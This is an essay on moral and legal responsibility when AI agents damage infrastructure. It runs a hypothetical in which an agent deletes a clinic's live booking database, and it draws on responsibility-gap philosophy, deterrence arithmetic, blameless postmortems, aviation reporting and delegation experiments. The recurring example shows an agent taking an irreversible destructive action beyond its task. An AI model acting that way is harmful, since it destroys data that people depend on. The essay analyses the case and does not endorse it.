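# Who is answerable when an AI agent damages infrastructure

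## What it means to be answerable for an automated system

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Companies now give agents access to infrastructure, the systems that other people and services depend on, such as power plants, roads, cloud servers and production databases, which hold a working service's live records. Some of the agents' changes cause outages, lost data or break-ins. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than twenty years about who should answer for this kind of harm. They disagree partly because the word "responsible" has several meanings.

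Suppose a company runs the appointment bookings for a city's public clinics. One evening the booking page becomes slow, and an engineer asks an AI agent to fix it. The agent finds a full disk, classifies the largest database on it as an old copy, and deletes that database. It was the live database, and the clinics lose a week of appointments. Five people had a part in this. A developer at another firm built the agent. A manager at the booking company bought it and told the staff to use it. An administrator gave it a credential that allowed it to delete databases as well as read them. The engineer set the task. A colleague on call had the agent's log open and could have stopped it.

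All five helped to cause the loss, in the weak sense that it would probably not have happened without them. But causing harm is only one meaning of responsibility. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to show how the meanings get mixed up, and *Hart on Responsibility* lists the four he separated: the duties of a role, causation, liability, and the capacity to be held responsible at all. The colleague on call, for instance, had a role that the developer did not.

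The most useful distinction for the deleted database is between owing an explanation and deserving blame. Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), calls the duty to explain "answerability" and treats it as a first stage, before blame. If I drive into your parked car, I owe you an explanation of how it happened, whether or not you then blame me. Swerving to avoid a small boy would justify what I did, and a steering failure in a properly maintained car would excuse it. If I swerved to avoid a snail, you will probably blame me.

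Duff calls the second stage liability, and he includes moral blame in it. The word more commonly has a purely legal meaning. A person or company is liable when the law requires them to pay or be punished, whether or not they were morally at fault. The booking company, for example, may have to compensate the clinics under its contract even if nobody who works there did anything wrong. But a criminal conviction also condemns someone as a wrongdoer, so Duff objects to offences such as letting polluting matter into controlled water, which a person in England can commit without having had any way of knowing about the pollution.

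English law also has a middle course. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food commits an offence unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions, so the prosecution does not have to show that she was careless. Duff calls this strict answerability without strict liability, and he thinks everyday morality already works that way. Under the same approach, someone would have to account for the database deletion before anyone had shown fault.

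It is hard to say who is answerable when an AI agent does the deleting, because each of the five people can deny having done it. Duff distinguishes such denials, like "it was Jones, not I, who drove into your car", from excuses.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. Before blaming John, we would want to know whether he was aware of what the button did, of whatever made pressing it wrong, and of what might follow. As for the consequences, most philosophers require only that he could reasonably have foreseen them. Some also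 require that he believed he had an alternative.

They disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Some hold that John must have believed this specific kind of event could happen, while others require only that he believed somebody might get hurt. Under the stricter standard, hardly anyone is to blame for the clinics' loss, because nobody imagined the agent mistaking that database for a copy that evening. Under the looser standard, an administrator who knew that agents sometimes delete the wrong thing knew enough to be blamed.

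Ignorance is also a poor excuse when it is the person's own fault. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would still blame him, and the same goes for an administrator who never checked what the credential allowed. A minority say that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he realised at the time that it was wrong. This view would excuse many careless people, which is a reason to doubt it.

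An ordinary maintenance script satisfies both conditions fairly easily. The engineer writes the commands, or can read them, and the computer runs only those commands. An agent, however, writes its commands as it goes, based on what it finds on the disk, so the same request might lead to a harmless restart one night and a deletion the next. The engineer controls the agent's goal and the administrator controls its permissions, but neither controls the particular act or could have listed the possible acts beforehand.

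### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias based the argument of *The responsibility gap* (2004) on this weakening of knowledge and control. He had worked as a programmer before turning to philosophy (The Irish Times, 2023), and much of the paper is about programmers losing control of what they make.

He starts from ordinary machines. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by providing a manual that sets out what the machine will do in normal use. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, but responsibility returns to the manufacturer if the machine departs from the manual. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. You are responsible if you burn down your house with a candle that works properly, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

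Learning machines do not behave only as a manual describes. Matthias orders programming techniques by how much control the programmer loses. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every statement and can inspect it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its maker can only test it and watch how it behaves. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, may continue while the machine is in service, and then mistakes are part of how the machine works. Matthias's example is an adaptive elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. In genetic programming, the machine produces the program. Finally, an autonomous agent operates out of its maker's sight, so the maker may learn of a fault long after it has happened. As the maker's influence on the machine shrinks, the influence of its surroundings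 grows.

Matthias thinks that in more and more cases a human supervisor cannot make up for the loss, either in principle or for economic reasons. The machine may have information that the supervisor lacks, or it may work too fast for anyone to follow. He also thinks that society will not give up such machines, since simpler programs cannot do the same jobs. Some harms will therefore fall into a responsibility gap, where someone seems to owe an answer but no one had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame.

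Not all of this applies to the deleted database. The language model inside a typical agent does not change its weights while it works, so it is not learning as the elevator was. But the agent's behaviour still depends heavily on the files, messages and errors it encounters. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that keep a running state, remember earlier interactions and adapt over time. So it still seems true that makers cannot predict an agent's particular acts.

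The claim about supervision is weaker. One of Matthias's examples is a lung-cancer program for rural areas without an experienced pathologist, where it makes little sense to require a pathologist to check every result. The booking company, however, had an engineer and a colleague on call. If the company let the agent run unchecked to save staff time, someone made that decision and can explain it.

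Matthias is also quick to dismiss statistical knowledge. He argues in a footnote that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help with responsibility. But we regularly blame people for running risks, and statistics describe risks. Someone who knows that an agent deletes the wrong thing once in a thousand runs knows enough to keep a backup. Matthias later put more weight on the firms, telling The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

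### Sparrow's argument by elimination

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) raises a similar problem in the ethics of war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, with no targeting error or confusion in its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers and rejects three candidates for the charge.

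The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but the weapon could attack the wrong targets even if they were not. If they warned the buyers that this could happen, whoever sends the weapon into battle anyway takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow likens blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

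Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. They have a precedent in long-range artillery, where whoever orders the firing answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison if "autonomous" only means unpredictable. He thinks it fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions but don't determine them. Punishing the officer would mean punishing someone for decisions they did not control.

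The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering that moves us enough to feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. No machine planned when he wrote came close to suffering in that way. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little about morality to deserve punishment themselves. He concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.

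This conclusion depends on what soldiers owe to the people they kill, and a clinic that has lost its calendar is not owed quite the same thing. Sparrow's process of elimination might still apply, though. It works reasonably well for excusing the developer of the booking company's agent, provided the developer was careful and gave fair warning. It is less convincing for the people who put the agent to work. Sparrow admits that he cannot fully explain the sense in which an autonomous weapon "could" attack a different target from the intended one, and without that explanation it is hard to see how an agent that misclassifies a database differs from a shell that lands wide. The administrator and the engineer would then be answerable for the damage, as an artillery officer is for a stray shell.

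Others have challenged his rejection of the machine as the answerable party. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future robots could register criticism, correct themselves, and so be blameworthy without feeling pain. Leibo and colleagues set blame aside and draw on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. They suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's funds, mainly when the agent has outlived its owner or nobody can find the owner. The booking company's agent has an owner the clinics can find, so they have little need for this remedy.

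### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow were both looking at one problem out of four. They add that learning machines did not create it. Large organisations have always been able to do harm through so many small contributions that no individual is to blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. (Some philosophers go further and deny that autonomous systems need create a gap at all, a position that *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends.)

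The *culpability gap*, the one described so far, occurs when something goes wrong that should not have, and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In the example, the developer issued a warning, the manager relied on the developer, the administrator followed company practice, the engineer made a reasonable request, and the colleague on call had seconds to react.

A *moral accountability gap* opens when people cannot explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a nurse may ask the engineer why the appointments have disappeared. He can say that the agent treated the live database as a copy, but not why, and he may be unsure how much the wording of his instructions contributed. The gap arises partly because models are opaque and partly because firms often keep the workings of their products secret from the people who use them.

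Because the clinics are public, this case involves a *public accountability gap*. Officials must explain themselves to a forum, such as a city council, that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Here the council questions the head of the health department, who refers it to the booking company, which refers it to the agent's developer. The people who understand the failure are private contractors with no duty to explain it to the council.

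The *active responsibility gap* concerns what people do before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two forms of it. Some people do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, like a manager who believes her only duty was to buy a well-reviewed product. Others know their duty but lack the skill or resolve to carry it out. The administrator may have been uneasy about giving the agent the power to delete, but not known how to restrict it or how to refuse a superior who was in a hurry.

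Fixing one gap can leave another in place. A complete log of the agent's actions would help the engineer answer the nurse, but it might show only that nobody was to blame. The gaps also make each other worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect people who can regularly escape blame to have less reason to take care. They also note a danger raised by John Danaher of the University of Galway. When people want to see a wrongdoer punished but find nobody who deserves it, a mismatch he calls a retribution gap, they may look for a scapegoat.

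### Arming an agent and supervising it

People can control an agent before it runs and while it runs. A person arms an agent by giving it the power to change a live system, which includes setting its credentials, what it may touch and when its access ends. The administrator armed the booking company's agent. With a read-only credential, the agent could have made the same mistake about the database without deleting anything.

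A running agent can be under one of three levels of human oversight. With a human *in the loop*, the agent cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the agent acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can intervene. With humans *out of the loop*, nobody approves or watches, and people find out what the agent did from the results. The same agent can work at all three levels for different tasks. For example, it might wait for approval before deleting anything, restart servers while a colleague watches, and read logs unattended.

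Having a human in the loop, who must approve a system's actions, does not settle who is answerable for them. Sparrow doubted that armed forces would keep this arrangement for long, since approval takes time and a faster enemy would win. He also pointed out that even if they did keep it, a fighter pilot who makes the final decision to fire may be relying on a computer's reading of the radar to tell friend from foe. Someone who approves an agent's request to "delete old copy" depends in the same way on the agent's description of the database. Longo (2026), writing about drone swarms in disaster response in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, holds that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does, and that a human in the loop does not guarantee this. He warns that without clearly assigned roles, the nearest operator tends to become a "moral crumple zone", blamed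 for a failure over which he or she had little control.

Arming the agent looks like a more promising stage at which to assign responsibility. It happens before the harm, usually without time pressure, and the person doing it chooses the agent's powers from a list. That person still cannot predict how the agent will use those powers, but can know the worst they permit.

On one view, people are less restrained from causing harm when no one can be personally punished for what a machine does. On the other, a named human who arms the system can be made to answer for it. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) anticipated this second view when they proposed that a person of high standing accept responsibility for military robots in advance.

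## The argument that people are less restrained when no one can be punished

The view that machines weaken restraint starts from fear. People hold back from some harmful acts because they might personally suffer for them, and a machine has no such worry. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Fear of personal punishment restrains people from harmful actions.
2. A machine cannot fear punishment.
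3. When a machine carries out an action, its involvement helps to shield the humans behind it from punishment.
4. So harmful actions face less restraint when people carry them out through machines.

A machine's inability to fear punishment matters less than it might seem, because the person using it can still be afraid. It matters most when the machine replaces another person. Suppose the manager at the booking company wants to destroy records that the city's auditors have asked for. If he tells the administrator to delete them, she may refuse because she could lose her job or face charges. An agent might also refuse if its developer trained it to, but not out of fear for itself. With an agent, the manager's plan needs only one person willing to take a risk, instead of two.

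*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) explains that a legal penalty can influence a robot only if someone has included the penalty in the calculation the robot uses to choose its actions. For example, the programmer of a self-driving car can forbid it to cross a red light, or can assign crossing a cost that reflects the chance of a fine and of a crash. A fine of any size will have no effect on a robot that gives no weight to money. The law therefore has to work through the companies that design, own or run the robot, but even a perfectly rational company will disregard a penalty that it expects someone else to pay.

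Most of the argument therefore depends on the claim about shielding, which has some support. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) argue that criminal law falls short when an AI system causes certain kinds of harm and nobody can identify a human criminal behind it. Machines may also make wrongdoing easier to hide. Lemley and Casey point out that corporate conspiracies often collapse because so many people know about them, and a company that relies on robots may need fewer people to keep the secret.

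Some people may deliberately use an AI agent to avoid blame. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) discusses "agency laundering", in which a person or company uses an algorithm to distance itself from an outcome for which it is responsible. The paper counts Air Canada's defence of its customer-service chatbot as an attempt. The defence failed, and the ruling made the airline as responsible for the accuracy of the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website. So using an AI agent can offer little protection when the victim knows who owns the system and wants money. But the argument is about personal punishment, and a manager whose employer pays the bill may have little to fear unless the employer passes some of the cost on to him.

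### Retribution, deterrence and inhibition

Retribution is deserved punishment for a past wrong, in proportion to its seriousness. Someone who believes in retribution would punish even if no good came of it. Deterrence is the use of a threatened penalty to prevent future wrongs, and its strength depends on how likely and how severe people expect the penalty to be. Inhibition is the reluctance people feel about doing harm, whether or not anyone would find out. Most people, for example, refrain from pushing strangers down stairs without considering the prison sentence.

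Courts rely on people's inhibition against harming others more than they usually admit. Lemley and Casey note that American courts value a human life at wildly different amounts, and suggest that this may work acceptably because people are instinctively averse to injuring others, so deterrence depends less on the threat of having to pay.

The numbered argument is about deterrence, since its first step concerns fear of punishment. But delegation might also weaken inhibition, even if the penalty stayed the same. Typing "free up some space" into a chat window may feel less like destroying the clinics' records than typing the deletion command does. Experiments on delegation to machines test whether people behave worse when they act indirectly like this.

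Retribution restrains people only because punishing those who deserve it also warns everyone else. Public anger about an outage can therefore be strong and still deter very few people, for example if the public blames the AI agent.

### How delegation could make a harmful act pay

Some invented numbers show how deterrence could fail. The manager would gain 10 by destroying the records. If he deletes them himself, he has a 0.5 chance of a penalty of 30, so his expected penalty is 0.5 × 30 = 15. He would lose 5 on average, so if he reasons this way, he leaves the records alone.

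Now suppose he asks an agent to "tidy up old files", wording the request so that the agent will probably delete the records. If anyone asks, he can say the agent misunderstood him, which reduces his expected penalty by 40 per cent, from 15 to 9. His gain from the act now exceeds the expected penalty by 1. The result is the same whether the excuse makes a penalty less likely or less severe.

| How the manager acts | Chance of penalty | Size of penalty | Expected penalty | Gain of 10 minus expected penalty |
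|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the records himself | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | −5 |
| Uses an agent, which makes guilt harder to prove | 0.3 | 30 | 9 | +1 |
| Uses an agent, which earns him a lighter penalty | 0.5 | 18 | 9 | +1 |
| Uses an agent after lawmakers raise the penalty | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | −5 |

The threat of punishment was not much more than enough to deter the manager in this example, so any cut of more than a third would have made it too weak. If the penalty had been 60, a 40 per cent cut would have left an expected penalty of 18, and he would still have had good reason to stop. So even if machines do shield people from punishment, the people who become more dangerous are those whom the threat was only just enough to deter.

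The last row of the table is the economist's usual answer. As Lemley and Casey describe it, following the economist Gary Becker, the law should raise the penalty as the chance of detection falls, so that the penalty multiplied by that chance equals the harm done. They explain that this troubles people because a certain year in prison and a one-in-ten chance of ten years have the same expected length, but the second policy punishes a few people very harshly to deter the rest. It would be even worse here, because some managers who blame the agent will be telling the truth. Heavier penalties can also make juries less willing to convict and lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection.

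The calculation leaves out inhibition. Suppose the manager dislikes cheating the auditors, and his reluctance counts as 4 against doing it. Together with the expected penalty of 9, that makes 13, which is more than the 10 he stands to gain, so the lower penalty alone would not change his mind. Using the agent would also have to reduce his reluctance to less than 1. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described how the law looks to a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences. The calculation without inhibition fits that man, but most administrators and engineers are not much like him.

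### Errors that nobody intended

The manager wanted the records gone, but nobody wanted the agent to delete the clinics' live database. The threat of punishment cannot deter people from something they never chose to do. In a case like the clinics', it can only change how much care people take beforehand.

The same 40 per cent cut in the penalty can also lead the administrator to skip a precaution. Suppose she could test the agent's permissions on a copy of the system, which would lower the chance of a wrongful deletion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. For her, the time and trouble of the test are as bad as a penalty of 3. If she would personally suffer a penalty of 100 for a deletion, the test reduces her expected penalty from 5 to 1. That reduction of 4 outweighs the burden of 3, so she runs the test. If the agent's involvement cuts the penalty to 60, the test reduces her expected penalty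 by only 2.4, so she skips it.

This assumes that she has some idea of the odds and thinks about penalties at all. People often do not. Lemley and Casey discuss *French v Dwiggins*, a 1984 Ohio case about a fatal motorcycle accident. A new statute had widened what relatives could recover for a wrongful death, and the court decided that nobody could reasonably expect the defendant to have acted differently under the old rule. An engineer trying to fix a slow booking page at night is probably in a similar position. He already wants to avoid deleting anything important, and he will hardly think about whether the penalty is somewhat larger or smaller.

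The administrator's choice is different because she can make it without time pressure, with the list of permissions in front of her. The same is true of the manager who decides how much time the staff may spend on trial runs. If personal punishment affects accidents with agents, it probably does so mostly through decisions like these.

### Danaher's retribution gap

Writers on this subject often cite Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), which is about people's desire to punish, not whether the threat of punishment restrains them. Danaher starts from the claim that when people suffer harm, they look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish. He argues that as robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for culprits among the robots and their makers. Like Sparrow, he thinks that robots cannot deserve punishment and that their makers often do not. The result is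 a "retribution gap" between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves.

Danaher gives three kinds of evidence for the desire to punish. People readily attribute events to an agent when there was none. In experiments, they punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. And people, including those who claim to care more about deterrence, tend to fit the punishment to what the person deserves. He thinks deserving punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. By this standard, an administrator who forgot to check one setting may owe the clinics an explanation, but she does not deserve retribution.

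Danaher predicts three effects of this gap. The first is scapegoating, either of a person, such as the nearest operator, or of the machine, which companies might encourage people to blame. Danaher cites an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a delivery robot less when it explained what it was doing, so a company that wanted the robot to take the blame would have a reason to keep it from explaining its actions. Second, the gap could weaken trust in the law. If courts keep finding that nobody is to blame for serious harm, people may decide that the courts are out of touch, and some may seek revenge themselves. Third, reformers who want criminal justice to concentrate on reducing harm may get a better hearing once the public sees cases that retribution cannot handle.

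Danaher is describing what victims and the public want after the harm, which doesn't imply that people become less careful when they use robots. The gap could open even if every manager and administrator behaved as well as before. He comes closest to discussing restraint when he considers making a company's senior managers answer for its robots as military commanders answer for their troops. He thinks this might encourage managers to release robots more cautiously and build in ways to shut the robots down, but that it might also punish people unfairly, so it does not simply close the gap.

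In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam tested whether punishing a machine satisfies the desire for punishment. In a pilot study, participants judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it. In the next study, participants who punished a machine felt a weaker sense of justice than those who punished a human. Two further studies reproduced some of these results but not all. Eng and Yam then looked at two aims that might explain the results. People may punish to tell the wrongdoer something or because they want the wrongdoer to suffer, and neither aim makes much sense with a machine.

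Other experiments support the same conclusion. Ungless and colleagues describe studies by Lima and colleagues, whose participants wanted to punish AI systems but doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence. In an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program split a shared fund unfairly, and participants gave up some of their own reward to reduce the computer's, though they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to the computer. The clinics' patients might feel brief relief on hearing that the company had deleted the agent, but Eng and Yam's results suggest that many would still want a person to answer for the lost appointments.

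### Whether the desire to punish should count

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts that people have a desire to punish but denies that it gives them a reason to do so. He borrows an evolutionary argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman. Anger makes people feel that a wrongdoer should suffer even if no good comes of it, but natural selection favoured anger because punishment had good effects, such as discouraging cheats. If the feeling exists because punishment was useful, it is not evidence that punishment is right when it does no good. Kraaijeveld concludes that people should learn to control the feeling when a robot does harm and nobody is to blame, for instance by rehearsing what they will think when it happens.

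Kraaijeveld's example is from Arizona, where an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had nothing to do with her death. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be sure what motivated the attackers, but some of them plausibly wanted revenge and took it on whatever self-driving vehicles were nearby.

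I find no reason in this to give up the argument about restraint, which values punishment only for its effects.

If anything, Wiegman's account of anger slightly supports this argument. If anger used to restrain people, then one deterrent is lost when a harm leaves nobody to be angry at. Kraaijeveld's advice also applies only when nobody is to blame, and the clinics have five people to question before they can conclude that.

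In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley makes a different objection to the argument. He is responding to the claim, in a popular image apparently of an old IBM presentation, that a computer can never be held accountable. Masley thinks this is true only in the sense that nobody can socially punish a computer. He sees social punishment as a clumsy means to better behaviour, since many people who suffer it go on behaving terribly. A company can record everything a self-driving car does, take it off the road, and reprogram it, which nobody may do to a human driver. When a Waymo car ran over a cat in San Francisco, everyone knew whose car it was. Masley roughly estimates that human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many of them drive off before anyone sees the number plate.

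This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine is dangerous simply because it feels no fear. The roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Lemley and Casey quote, makes the related point that punishing a machine that learns from rewards is essentially the same as fixing it. But fixing the booking company's agent does nothing about the hurried manager or the administrator who granted too much power. Masley himself says that people should not use computers to dodge accountability.

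For a fault to be corrected, someone must also notice it and have a reason to deal with it. An agent inside a company's database attracts much less attention than a branded car on a public street, and an engineer who catches it deleting the wrong file may restore the file and tell nobody. Whether he reports the error depends partly on what he expects to happen to him.

### Why aviation and software companies stopped punishing honest errors

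Fear of punishment can stop people from admitting harm as well as from causing it. Suppose the engineer who restored the file would face a penalty of 30 if he reported the incident. If he says nothing, there is a 0.2 chance that someone finds out, so his expected penalty is 6. Doubling the penalty makes matters worse, because he would then face 60 for reporting and an expected 12 for staying silent. If he stays silent, the company learns nothing about the fault, and next time there may be no copy to restore. This is the most serious practical objection to relying on personal punishment, and two industries have acted on it.

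Large software companies often review an outage without blaming anyone. Google's chapter *Postmortem Culture* describes how its site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, do this. After a serious incident they write a postmortem, which records what happened, the damage, the causes, what people did to fix it, and what they will change. Teams decide beforehand which events require one. Common triggers include any loss of data, an outage above a certain size, and a failure of the monitoring that should have raised the alarm. Senior engineers check the draft, and the team then shares it widely so that others can learn from it.

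The review is blameless in that its writers assume everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They still record who did what. At the booking company, they would write that the administrator gave the agent a credential that allowed deletion, and then ask why that seemed reasonable. Perhaps the software offered no narrower option, or the live database and the old copy had almost identical names. Google reasons that people who fear punishment will not report problems, and that systems are easier to fix than people.

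The chapter describes an engineer who released a change that unexpectedly took down a critical service. He reversed it at once, and the outage lasted four minutes. Colleagues gave him two small cash bonuses, and he received a round of applause at a company meeting in 2014. This is an easy case, since he had tested the change thoroughly and the damage was small. Google also claims that this culture has led to fewer outages, but it gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement, if any, comes from the absence of blame.

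*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces the American scheme for reporting aviation hazards to several causes, including the crash of a TWA airliner in Virginia in December 1974, which killed ninety-two people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme in 1975 for pilots and others to report hazards. Most aviation organisations opposed it. They distrusted the FAA because it both collected the reports and punished violations, and because they believed it had manipulated data from an earlier study of near collisions.

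An early FAA form promised no disciplinary action over most incidents reported within five days, but that was apparently not enough to win the organisations over. In 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA's analysts could telephone the reporter for details, and then removed the name and anything else that might identify the person. Under the original terms, a timely report protected everyone involved in the incident, including people who had not reported it. With NASA receiving the reports, the organisations agreed to recommend the scheme to their members. The booking company might conclude that staff will judge a promise of no punishment partly by who reads the report.

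The reports led to some clear improvements. After one warning, a major airport resurfaced a runway that became dangerously slippery in the rain. But people disagreed about the scheme's overall value. In a 1979 evaluation, the aviation community described significant safety benefits, while the FAA's responses were largely negative. Both sides had a stake in the answer, because pilots benefited from the immunity and the FAA had to enforce the rules. That year, the head of the FAA proposed ending what he called "blanket immunity" because he thought it prevented proper enforcement. The aviation community protested, and he settled for a compromise.

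Counting reports does not resolve this kind of dispute, because a higher count may mean more errors or more honesty. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals with what staff said about their teams. Edmondson expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but their recorded rates were higher. The rates ranged from about 2 to about 24 errors per thousand patient-days. She suspected that staff in the better-led units were more willing to discuss their mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, visited the units and ranked them by openness. The units he judged more open tended to have higher recorded rates. The sample was small, and the study did not randomly assign staff to more or less punitive managers. Still, it gives good reason not to credit a company with using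 agents safely just because its staff report few mistakes.

If the agent's log is complete and somebody reads it, the booking company can find out which database the agent deleted without anyone confessing. But the log will not show that the manager told the administrator to skip the usual trial, or that the colleague on call had stopped reading alerts because most were false. People have to volunteer those facts, which are often the ones the company needs to prevent another deletion.

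### What aviation still punishes

The reporting scheme never protected everyone. Under NASA's current terms, the waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and only if the person reports within ten days and has not been found guilty of another violation in the previous five years. It excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes any report of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The early FAA form also made exceptions for recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

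The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, which explains the policy to drone operators, states that the agency may still find that a person who qualifies broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate. Google likewise expects an engineer in a blameless review to explain what he did. Both practices remove punishment for honest errors but still hold people answerable, at least in part.

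The FAA also still tries to deter violations. According to its *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, when it decides on a penalty, it considers whether the violation was deliberate, what danger to others the person should have foreseen, and whether that part of aviation needs a special deterrent. The ten-day limit gives people a reason to report promptly, since someone who hides a mistake and is later caught has lost the protection.

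The argument about restraint still applies to the same kinds of conduct. A manager who uses an agent to destroy evidence and an engineer who erases the agent's log after an outage are both making a choice. The threat of punishment can influence them, but it will do so less if they expect the agent to take the blame. Punishing the engineer for an honest mistake during the outage, however, would probably discourage him from reporting mistakes more than it would make him careful.

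Many decisions about agents fall between these cases. An administrator may know that an agent occasionally deletes the wrong thing and still give it the power to delete, because everyone else does and the work is late. She did not mean to lose the clinics' appointments, but she knowingly ran the risk. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that people decide whether an act counts as an honest mistake or unacceptable conduct, so it matters a great deal who decides. The manager who set the deadline, for example, would have an obvious reason to call the administrator reckless.

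## Experiments on people who delegate to machines

Psychologists can test whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, 13 in four studies. They had more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

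Köbis and colleagues started from the idea that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and dislike others seeing them that way, so many stay honest even when they would gain by lying. This reluctance is a form of inhibition, since it works without any threat of punishment. The researchers expected it to weaken when a machine does the cheating, especially if the person never has to spell out what the machine should do.

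### Reporting dice through a machine

In the die-roll task, participants see ten rolls of a die, report the numbers, and earn one US cent for each point they report. Everyone in these experiments saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Cheating in this task predicts fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive selling, even though the sums are tiny.

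Study 1 had 597 American participants. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had to use a simple computer program.

| How participants reported the rolls | What they had to do | Participants | Honest (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter the ten numbers | 152 | 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | State which number to report for each face of the die | 142 | 75% |
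| Program with training data | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples for the program to learn from | 150 | 50% |
| Program with a goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 | 15% |

Of those who cheated with the dial, between a third and a half turned it all the way to profit.

The 15 per cent figure needs caution, because Köbis and colleagues treated every setting short of "maximize accuracy" as cheating, so someone who chose a middle setting as a compromise counted as a partial cheat. The main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. But the dial still offered profit as an option, which participants may have taken as permission, while people who reported in person were not offered a choice between profit and accuracy.

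### Why a vague goal loosens restraint

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6", which is plainly a lie. With the dial, the participant only asks for profit, and the program produces the false numbers by changing randomly chosen rolls until the total reaches a target. The participant can say, or privately believe, that he only wanted a good result and the program did the lying. A manager who asks an agent to "tidy up old files" can make the same excuse.

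The results mostly fit this explanation, since honesty fell as the instructions became less explicit. But on this explanation, writing a rule for lying should feel about as wrong as lying in person. Honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent when people wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected. Handing over the act may weaken restraint a little even when the instructions are explicit. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the idea that lying felt less wrong when the instructions were vaguer remains an inference from what people did.

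Delegation can also improve behaviour. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found that people who delegated acted more for the common good in a game where a group faces a shared risk. In the die-roll task, by contrast, the only way to gain from the program was to cheat. Keeping a booking service running partly resembles both situations, because everyone loses if the service fails, but an individual can save time by skipping a precaution.

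### When people could refuse to delegate

People who used a program in Study 1 had no choice, but those offered one in Study 2, which had 801 participants, could report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated whichever method was on offer: 104 of 195 with rules, 103 of 201 with training data and 99 of 200 with the dial. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that the vaguer methods would attract more people, since they made cheating easier.

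When delegation was voluntary, honesty among those who delegated was almost the same as in Study 1. If the dial had mainly attracted people who already meant to cheat, honesty should have been lower. It seems more likely that the dial changed the behavior of fairly ordinary people.

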